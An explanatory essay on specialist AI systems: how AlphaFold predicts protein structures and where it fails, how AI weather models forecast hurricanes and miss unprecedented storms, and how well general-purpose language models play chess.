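*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes a network with two main parts. The Evoformer computes how the protein's amino acids relate to one another, and the structure module converts those relations into positions in space.

Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates two tables. One represents the alignment, with a row for each related protein and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues. To carry information from the alignment to the pairs, a block multiplies each protein's entries in two columns and adds the results across all the proteins, so a consistent pattern in the two columns affects the entry for that pair. The pair table also influences which parts of the alignment the network attends to.

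The blocks also compare pairs of residues. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) For every three residues, the network uses its information about two of the pairs to revise its information about the third. DeepMind built in these comparisons, but the network learned how to use them.

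The structure module treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them step by step. It can temporarily break the chain, which lets every part of the protein adjust at once without moving its neighbours. Small additional networks then set the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that differ from one amino acid to another.

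AlphaFold then feeds its results back into the network and repeats the process, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Over four passes through 48 blocks, the network can revise the structure up to 192 times. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape at each stage. For one protein, the prediction settled on the right shape within the first few blocks, while for a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging pieces almost to the end.

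### Training and confidence

The main part of AlphaFold's training objective is the frame-aligned point error. For each residue k, the calculation lines up the predicted triangle with the true one, then measures how far every atom i is from its true position. If d(k, i) is that distance, the error is proportional to

average over all k and i of min(d(k, i), cap)

The cap stops a few atoms that are far out of place from dominating the total. Suppose a protein has two equal halves, and the network predicts each half perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle, so that lining up either half leaves every atom in the other 20 ångströms out of place. Half of the distances are then 0 and half are 20, which a cap of 10 reduces to 10, so the average is 5. A single alignment of the whole protein would spread the error across both halves and hide that each was right. Lining up the triangles also lets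 the training penalise mirror images, which have the right distances between atoms but the wrong handedness.

AlphaFold also predicts its own accuracy, giving each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. A score above 70 generally means the backbone is right, and one above 90 indicates high accuracy throughout. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. Because each residue has its own score, a biologist can rely on one part of a prediction and disregard another.

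AlphaFold 2 trained on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of predicted and measured structures. This provided more training data, but it had no check equivalent to the final result of a self-play game, which can expose a confident mistake. AlphaFold 2 also used databases of protein sequences, the largest of which contained 2.2 billion proteins.

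At CASP14, AlphaFold's median error in backbone positions was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, excluding the worst 5 per cent of residues in each prediction. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. In the category for proteins with few relatives of known structure, AlphaFold scored 87, compared with 30 to 50 for earlier winners. It also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in its training data.

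AlphaFold is harder to compare with people than a chess engine is, because no one can work out a protein's atomic structure by looking at its sequence. It was instead compared with other programs, some of them guided by experts, and with laboratory measurements. It easily beat the programs, and its predictions often came close to the measurements. But its successor, AlphaFold 3, lost to an expert-guided entry at predicting the shapes of RNA, a different kind of molecule.

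### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 worked only with proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they fit together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) reports that, in all but one category, AlphaFold 3 substantially outperformed tools built for a single type of interaction.

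The new version processes the alignment much less. A simpler network, the Pairformer, replaces the Evoformer and works mainly on the table of pairs. A diffusion module replaces the structure module. In training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' true positions, and the network learns to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, it starts with random positions and removes the noise in steps. The module needs no rigid triangles or special rules for amino acids, so it can place a drug's atoms the same way it places a protein's.

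Making AlphaFold broader within molecular biology did not make it worse at proteins, but DeepMind had to balance the training data. Some abilities peaked early in training and then declined, probably because the network was memorising a small set of examples, while others were still improving. DeepMind changed how often training drew on each type of data and stopped when the weighted average of performance across abilities was highest. Developers of a specialist system can therefore influence how good it is at each skill within its speciality, at least when they can sort the training data by skill.

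### What AlphaFold learned and what others supplied

AlphaFold 2's programmers built in a lot of knowledge about geometry, including the triangle comparisons, the rigid backbone pieces and a design that gives the same answer however the molecule is turned. Jumper and colleagues credit these features with helping the network learn efficiently from limited data. But Abramson and colleagues found that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy, and AlphaFold 3 then dropped the rigid pieces and the built-in treatment of rotation. As with Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, removing much of the built-in knowledge did not make the system any less narrow.

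The laboratory data are harder to replace. Thousands of researchers spent decades building the Protein Data Bank, which was AlphaFold's only source of measured structures. But AlphaFold needed fewer of these structures than one might expect. The researchers who built OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, retrained it on random samples of the archive. According to Nielsen, 1,000 structures were enough to match the first AlphaFold, and 10,000 brought it close to full performance. When the researchers removed 95 per cent of the known types of fold from the training data, the network still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold, so it had done more than memorise known folds.

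AlphaFold also depends on evolutionary information from related protein sequences. Removing the two largest collections of environmental sequences from its search cut its average CASP14 score by 6.1 points, with most of the loss on a few proteins. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, give a starker example using the TM-score, which compares a predicted shape with the true one and is 1 for a perfect match. On 334 protein chains, a later model called OpenDDE scored 0.94 with alignments of related sequences and 0.44 without them. ESMFold, which reads only the one sequence, scored 0.87, but it relies on a network already trained on enormous numbers of protein sequences, so its evolutionary information is in its parameters instead of its input.

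Evolution also made the problem easier by limiting which proteins exist. A chain that folds unreliably is usually of little use to an organism, so natural selection tends to eliminate it. The proteins that remain are a tiny fraction of all possible chains, and they reuse a limited range of folds. In simplified mathematical models, finding the best fold for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. AlphaFold could succeed without solving this general problem because it mostly handles chains that evolution kept.

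Evolution found many proteins that fold reliably, but this doesn't show that there is a quick way to calculate their shapes. The search took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and no shapes had to be predicted because physics folded every chain. Evolution's success therefore doesn't support the argument, made by some people, that the relationship between sequence and shape must be simple enough for a machine to learn and that AlphaFold's success was predictable.

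The evidence better supports a more modest version of the argument. Evolution produced a limited range of proteins and left a record of which changes each could tolerate, and biologists had sampled both extensively before DeepMind began work on AlphaFold. Anyone who cites AlphaFold as a model for specialist systems in other fields has to ask whether those fields have a similarly limited range of cases and as much existing data.

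### Related skills

AlphaFold 2 was useful for tasks DeepMind had not trained it to do. It learned from single protein chains, but soon after its release researchers found that simple changes to the input let it predict how two proteins fit together. DeepMind later trained a more accurate version specifically for this task. AlphaFold 2 also arranged side chains correctly around a zinc ion in one CASP14 protein, although it had no way to represent the zinc.

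AlphaFold 2's failures can be informative too. It tends to draw stretches of protein that have no fixed shape as long, loose ribbons with low confidence scores, so biologists can use the output to find these disordered regions. Protein designers use AlphaFold to check a new sequence before making the protein, and they can discard the design if the predicted shape differs from the one they want. Nielsen cites a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory method.

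All of these skills draw on what AlphaFold learned about how molecules fit together. They resemble the chess transformer's ability to handle positions it had never seen, except that biologists divide their subject into more separately named tasks. AlphaFold's data and training objective concerned only molecules, and it has no output for writing a paragraph or choosing a chess move.

### Where the predictions fail

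Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold was trained to reproduce the static structures in the Protein Data Bank. Abramson and colleagues give the example of cereblon, which is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when it binds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Running the program many times does not solve the problem, because the variation between its predictions does not match the range of shapes a real protein adopts.

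Proteins with few known relatives are also difficult. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than 100 helps little. AlphaFold 3 depends on alignments much as an earlier AlphaFold version for complexes did. Unlike that version, it also tends to invent compact structure in disordered regions. DeepMind reduced this tendency by training AlphaFold 3 on the earlier version's predictions, which show disordered regions as loose ribbons. The invented parts usually have very low confidence scores.

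Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, looked for a weakness other than these gaps in coverage. They studied co-folding models, which predict the shape of a protein together with a molecule that binds to it. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on proteins they had altered so that the molecule should no longer bind.

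One test used the protein CDK2 and ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues help hold it in CDK2's binding site. Masters and colleagues removed those attractions by replacing every residue lining the site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four models still put ATP in the site in much the same position. They then replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. Two models left ATP entirely inside the site, and the other two moved it but still tended to place it in that area. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

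The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. But the results were similar for MEK1, whose structure with the tested drug was not in the training data. Three of the models kept the drug in almost the same place after every change. MEK1 belongs to the same large family of enzymes as CDK2, so the models could still have been identifying a familiar type of protein from the residues the researchers left unchanged.

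Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes with these changes. For more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 made the same prediction after the researchers disrupted the binding site. This also happened when its confidence score was high. Among predictions with scores above 80, it placed the molecule in its original position 78 per cent of the time with the site intact and 42 to 52 per cent with the site disrupted.

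The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar molecule so that it could form fewer bonds with its protein, Chai-1 moved it out of the binding site immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. The expected answers in all these tests came from chemical reasoning, not from laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, so a few of the molecules might still bind weakly. Weak binding could not explain the overlapping atoms, or so many unchanged predictions after such drastic alterations. The models most likely rely partly on recognising which kinds of protein bind which molecules, and only partly on the forces between atoms.

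*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also found that the accuracy of current models correlates strongly with how similar a test case is to their training data. Drug designers often want predictions for unfamiliar molecules or mutated proteins, where these models are least reliable. KataGo had a similar weakness in Go and could lose in positions that rarely came up in training.

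The predictions can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new binding molecules that used either AlphaFold 2 models or laboratory structures. Both approaches produced similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. In those searches, a separate physics-based program scored how well each molecule fitted.

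### The end of the AlphaFold team

AlphaFold's creators have largely moved on. In June 2026, John Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). He had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold 2. In August, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* followed up on a Financial Times report that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated team. DeepMind said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

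Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers have left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Others have joined Isomorphic Labs or work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and projects that use Google's Gemini models. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the Financial Times that the company had spent nine years pursuing specific grand challenges and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

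John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that the break-up was not surprising, because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. He expected little effect on the field, since other groups now build their own versions and extensions. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have made the same decision. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. Both were talking about the original problem, and Moult noted that predicting how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them remains unsolved. AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still available.

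### Can a general-purpose language model do it?

When a language model works on protein structure, it usually runs a specialist program and reads the result. The skill remains in that program, so DeepMind's change of strategy does not mean that Gemini can replace AlphaFold.

Liu and colleagues asked versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to write out the coordinates of one atom per residue for 180 proteins, without tools. The models' average TM-scores were between 0.147 and 0.224. A random walk, which places each residue a short step in a random direction from the last, scored between 0.138 and 0.149. The best chat model was only slightly better than chance at a task on which specialist programs often score above 0.8.

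Writing hundreds of coordinates as text is an awkward way to describe a shape, and these scores understate what the models can predict about proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested predictions of simpler features, such as which residues far apart in the sequence touch. Three models did well above chance on 12 newly released proteins, without an alignment or their built-in tools. For one artificially designed protein, they got 11 of 20, 6 of 18 and 9 of 20 proposed contacts right. The study did not run AlphaFold on the same proteins, and a list of contacts is much less detailed than a structure accurate to the width of an atom.

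Liu and colleagues also built a hybrid, Calpha, around Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model with 9 billion parameters. A specialist network encodes the protein and passes the result to Qwen. Calpha can reply in ordinary text, but if a user asks for a structure, Qwen produces a special signal and a second specialist network turns Qwen's internal activity into atomic positions. Calpha's average TM-score was 0.81 on the 334 chains and 0.64 on a set of CASP proteins, against 0.82 and 0.68 for a similar system that connected the two specialist networks directly. Adding the language model therefore brought no gain in accuracy, though it may not account for the whole gap, because the two systems also differed in their training.

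On 350 questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test, Calpha's training reduced Qwen's accuracy from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, or about 25 fewer correct answers. In a related experiment, reported in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026), several of the same researchers trained the same language model on 12,000 questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two residues touch. This time, its average score on ten tests of spatial, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.1 to 48.3 per cent. Training on questions with shuffled answers produced no gain, so practice with the question format cannot explain the improvement.

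The two experiments used different tests and changed the model to different degrees. Calpha's training adjusted all 9 billion of Qwen's parameters, while the second experiment left them fixed and trained a small add-on of 43 million. Either difference could explain why one model got worse at general questions and the other got better. In both experiments, training on proteins changed the model's performance on unrelated subjects. Both models kept most of their general ability, so neither became as narrow as AlphaFold.

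## Weather and hurricane forecasting models

Weather forecasters now use specialist AI systems every day. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using them in June 2025. Its staff consult models from Google DeepMind, the US National Weather Service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

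Most earlier forecasts came from supercomputers that solve the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. The AI models described here instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and once trained they run thousands of times faster.

### One step at a time

An AI weather model starts with the state of the atmosphere, such as the wind, temperature and pressure, at points on a grid that covers the globe. The network outputs the state a few hours later. The program then feeds that output back in as the new starting state and repeats the process until it reaches the day it wants. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write the step as

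x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

where x(t) is the state at time t, Δt is the length of the step, M is the network and θ stands for its parameters.

DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, predicts the weather in six-hour steps and produces a single forecast. Its successor, GenCast, uses 12-hour steps and produces an ensemble of many alternative forecasts. GenCast's grid has a point every quarter of a degree, for a total of just over a million points (721 × 1,440). Its network has about 57 million parameters, roughly a fifth as many as DeepMind's chess transformer.

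Like AlphaFold 3, GenCast uses diffusion. It turns random noise into a prediction of the weather 12 hours ahead, based on the recent weather. Each 12-hour step takes 39 runs of the network, so a 15-day forecast of 30 steps takes 1,170. Different noise produces a different forecast, and the spread among these forecasts indicates how uncertain the weather is.

Producing a single forecast has a drawback. Suppose a storm is equally likely to have winds of 20 or 40 metres per second. A network trained to minimise the squared error does best by predicting 30, which gives an error of 100 either way, whereas predicting 20 gives 0 or 400, an average of 200. The network learns to predict a wind speed that will not occur, and it misses the peak. DeepMind's newer models instead minimise the continuous ranked probability score:

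CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The score is the forecast's average error minus half the average difference between two independent draws from it. Suppose two storms are possible, one measuring 20 and the other 40. A firm forecast of 30 scores 10 in either case. A forecast that gives 20 and 40 equal chances is also off by 10 on average, but two draws from it differ by 10 on average, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Lower scores are better, so training on this objective rewards a network for showing both possibilities.

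### Reanalysis

GenCast learned from the years 1979 to 2018 in ERA5, ECMWF's record of the world's weather. To make this kind of record, called a reanalysis, ECMWF runs a physics model through past weather and repeatedly adjusts it to fit observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The model fills in the places and times that the observations miss.

The AI models therefore learn much of their physics second-hand, as the chess transformer learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations. Like AlphaFold, they also depend on decades of public data collection.

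Errors in the reanalysis also carry over to models trained on it. ERA5 understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes or typhoons depending on the ocean. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast and a newer DeepMind model, FGN, on storms from 2025. Both had been trained further on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but in forecasts up to several days ahead their peak winds were still too weak. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference winds. Because ERA5 has a similar bias, the original training data may be the cause, but the comparison cannot prove it.

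### DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. The accompanying announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind estimates that the field would normally need about a decade to improve that much.

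Forecasters previously needed coarse global models to predict a storm's track, which depends on global winds, and fine-grained local models to predict its strength, which depends on processes near the core. DeepMind trained one system for both jobs, using nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its grid spacing is 28 kilometres, far coarser than specialists had thought necessary for predicting strength, and DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why it works so well. As with AlphaFold 3, the designers made the system broader within its field, and it still led at the narrower task, in this case hurricane forecasting.

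The model's record in 2026 is a stricter test, because DeepMind had to issue the forecasts before it knew what the storms would do. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station WPLG Local 10, compared it with the NHC's official forecasts in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Through 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The two were about equal on storm strength, where HCCA, an NHC tool that blends several models and corrects their biases, performed best.

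The figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of DeepMind's *Nature* paper. This connection is a minor concern because forecast errors are simple to check against a storm's recorded path. The choice of storms matters more, because the comparison relies heavily on the unusually busy Pacific season. The Atlantic had no hurricane until Isaias in October, and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts no others there that year.

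DeepMind's model also did better on Isaias. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days ahead the model predicted the time of landfall in Florida to within a few hours, while the main American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late. One storm is weak evidence, but Chalumeau and colleagues, who work at French research institutes and the insurer AXA, found a similar advantage over a larger sample. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to the places where the storm went.

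Other AI models forecast some aspects of a hurricane much better than others. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at forecasting tracks, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming the historical average. A high score for "hurricane forecasting" could hide that difference, just as KataGo's rating hid its weakness with rings of stones.

### The forecasters' part

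The NHC's specialists see DeepMind's output, along with that of many other models, and decide how to combine them into the official forecast. The 30 per cent gap therefore means that, for tracks, the other models and the specialists' adjustments made the official forecast less accurate on average than DeepMind's alone.

A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours. Officials who have to order evacuations need a steadier forecast, so NHC forecasters change theirs gradually and deliberately accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped about while the official ones shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

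Forecasters also work out what a storm is doing now. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to determine a storm's current structure. DeepMind's model is very good at one part of forecasting, but forecasters still do the rest, including deciding when to trust the model.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

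People most need warning of the most extreme storms, which also provide the fewest examples to learn from. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record. To test whether an AI model could forecast such events, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, which made those storms gray swans for the model. They used FourCastNet because it takes little enough computation to retrain many times.

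Sun and colleagues measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They tested on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, with each network starting from different random parameters.

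| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping every strong storm | Much the same |
| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Categories 3 to 5), also a quarter | Failed to predict the intensification |
| Those from the western Pacific only | Some skill in the western Pacific |
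| Those from the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The networks that had never seen a strong tropical cyclone could follow a storm's early growth. As the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the limit of their training data, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began with the storm already past that limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast showed a moderate Category 3 storm at most, with no sign that anything was wrong.

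A simple shortage of data cannot explain the failure, since the networks in the second row of the table lost just as many samples and did well. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the failure, because the networks in the first three rows were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and the tracks of strong storms.

FourCastNet could not extrapolate from weak tropical storms to strong ones. Its training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms, versions trained without strong storms from that region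 did about as well as those trained on everything.

In the experiment, whether the networks predicted the intensification depended on whether their training had included storms of similar strength. Missing physics doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a real cyclone, the pull towards the low-pressure centre roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance, but the networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly and still predicted the intensification.

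Sun and colleagues expected models newer than FourCastNet to share its limit because they learn in the same way, but retraining them to test this would have cost far more. A follow-up paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examined a real case instead. In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell on the Dubai area in 12 hours. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the models' training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both predicted more than 50. The training data included storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned from those. They found no evidence that the models had learned from weaker storms.

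An event can break every local record and still resemble events elsewhere that an AI model was trained on. Events without precedent anywhere are still harder for AI models to forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did. Physics-based models have an advantage here because their equations apply to storms of any strength, even if their grids are too coarse to represent the storms well.

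One possible remedy is to generate the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm, until a weather model turned it towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested StormGen, which generates rainfall patterns, by withholding 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training and comparing its storms with them. StormGen received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, which makes its task easier than a forecaster's. Synthetic storms like these could fill gaps in a forecasting model's training data, but the model would still need testing on real ones.

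### Measurements that text does not contain

A language model that has read meteorology textbooks can explain why hurricanes form, but forecasting one depends on a different kind of data. FourCastNet represents the atmosphere at a single moment with 20 variables at each of about a million points, or some 21 million numbers. Its training data contain a new set of these numbers for every six hours over 37 years. Ordinary text includes weather reports and accounts of famous storms, but almost nothing from which a network could learn how one of these states turns into the next, so there is little reason to expect a language model to learn forecasting from any amount of it.

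This is an inference from the data, not an experimental result. Developers could also train a language model on the measurements, as Calpha's makers did with protein structures, but the skill would then come from the measurements.

Weather models therefore support the possibility claim but add little to the transfer claim. Their skill is separate from a language model's largely because the two are trained on different data. Text is not naturally divided in this way between subjects such as programming and biology.

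A language model that lacks a skill may also be able to build its users a program that has it, if the data are available. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for ECMWF's AI forecasts, which make storms too weak. The correction brought their predictions of storm strength close to the best operational forecasts. Claude Fable 5 designed and built all of it in a few hours, using a handful of instructions from one scientist.

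## Chess played by general-purpose language models

Chess games, unlike weather measurements, are common in ordinary text, because players record their moves and websites publish enormous numbers of games. A language model can therefore learn some chess during pretraining. This lets researchers study chess skill in a network that has many other skills, which they can't do with a chess engine because it only plays chess.

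### How well they play

On one independent leaderboard, language models play full games against each other and against engines with known ratings on Lichess. A model receives the position and the moves so far as text and replies with a move. After an illegal move, the model gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. These were some of the ratings in November 2026, using each model's best-rated setting.

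| Player | Released | Rating | 95 per cent range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateurs | – | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
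| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 | 414 to 631 | 47 |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

The ranges of the top three overlap, so their order could still change. The leaderboard's operator uses survey data to convert the top three ratings to roughly 2130, 1760 and 1650 on FIDE's scale, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon a strong club player. The operator also expects language models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at spotting and exploiting a repeated weakness.

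Ratings near the bottom mostly measure whether a model can follow the rules. GPT-4's first attempts at a move were legal 86.9 per cent of the time. If its retries did equally well, it would fail twice in a row, and so forfeit, on about 1.7 per cent of moves. At that rate it would forfeit half of its 40-move games. A program that picks legal moves at random never forfeits, so it can outrank GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts are legal 99.5 per cent of the time, and by the same calculation it would forfeit about one game in a thousand.

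Other tests produce very different figures. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on one chess leaderboard in April and, in the 27 May issue, at 1511 on another, 21 points behind GPT-5.5. On the independent leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 2178, more than 1,600 points ahead of GPT-5.5. A difference in scale would shift both models together, so it cannot explain why the gap between them changes so much. The tests probably differ in how they present the game or handle mistakes, and some models cope with one format much better than another.

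Ratings from two pools can be compared more safely through an opponent that appears in both. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played more than 800 games, and the best, OpenAI's o3, finished 272 rating points below the chess engine Maia-1100. The independent leaderboard places o3 294 points below Maia-1100, which is close to the *ChessArena* result. It places Gemini 4 Carbon, released 19 months after o3, 615 points above Maia-1100. Based on the leaderboard ratings, o3's expected score over 100 games against Maia-1100 is about 16, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is about 97.

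Chess engines are still far ahead of language models. Bhaskar and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and Stockfish at 2838 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings, even though they limited Stockfish to examining 3,000 positions per move, a tiny fraction of its usual number.

### Epoch AI's puzzles

A full game tests many skills at once, including keeping track of the board for dozens of moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) isolates the choice of a single move. It has 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish, and a model gets credit only for finding that move.

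Epoch AI generated the positions by computer, so they do not appear in any book or database. Its program played six random moves for each side, then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched for positions with only one best move, which the weaker version had missed. The program discarded positions where the best move was simply to take an undefended piece or to capture a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

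Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. Players rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation both got 75 per cent right, while one rated 2265 got 50 per cent and one rated 1700 got 47 per cent. The fifth, rated 2000 on a website, got 40 per cent. These figures are rough, since a player who gets 15 out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 53 to 89 per cent. The 20 puzzles were also harder than average, at least for AI models, which scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them than on the full set.

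When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40 per cent. The three models now at the top of the leaderboard were all released later. An outside audit found that several Claude configurations often ran out of space while reasoning and never submitted a move, so some scores understated what the models could do. In October 2026 Epoch AI retested every model it could, using a version of the test that gives a model another chance to answer if it runs out of space.

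### Chess in the training data

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is more than three years old and writes no reasoning before it moves, yet it outranks every other model on the leaderboard that plays without reasoning and many newer ones that do reason. Two chat versions of GPT-3.5 are rated about 1,900 and 2,100 points lower. Because the three models are so closely related, general ability cannot explain a gap that large.

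Training data is the obvious possible explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's skill at chess. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure covers only GPT-4, so it is an inference that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection.

GPT-4's rating of 6 shows that having chess games in the training data is not enough. The format of the task may matter as much. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was designed to continue text, and it would have learned to continue game records from the chess data. Chat models have had further training to hold conversations, which may make the same knowledge harder to use. Liu and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind in GPT-4.1, whose moves were legal 68 per cent of the time when it was given only the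 position and 75 per cent when it was also given the game so far in standard notation.

A much smaller network shows the effect of chess data more clearly. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions and their best moves. The best version learned from 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, and found the right move in 84.6 per cent of test positions that led to a forced checkmate. ChessGPT, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters and extra training on chess websites, games and commentary, did so in 27.9 per cent.

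KinGPT comes close to the experiment that DeepMind did not run with its chess transformer. Its input and output are text characters, as any language model's could be, so its narrowness comes mainly from its data. The test is imperfect, because a network this small would learn little about other subjects from any data. The skill was narrow even within chess. A version trained only on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games found the right move in the same checkmate puzzles 2.2 per cent of the time, and 28 per cent of its moves were legal. That version also had about 1/240 as much data, so the amount of data may matter as much as the type.

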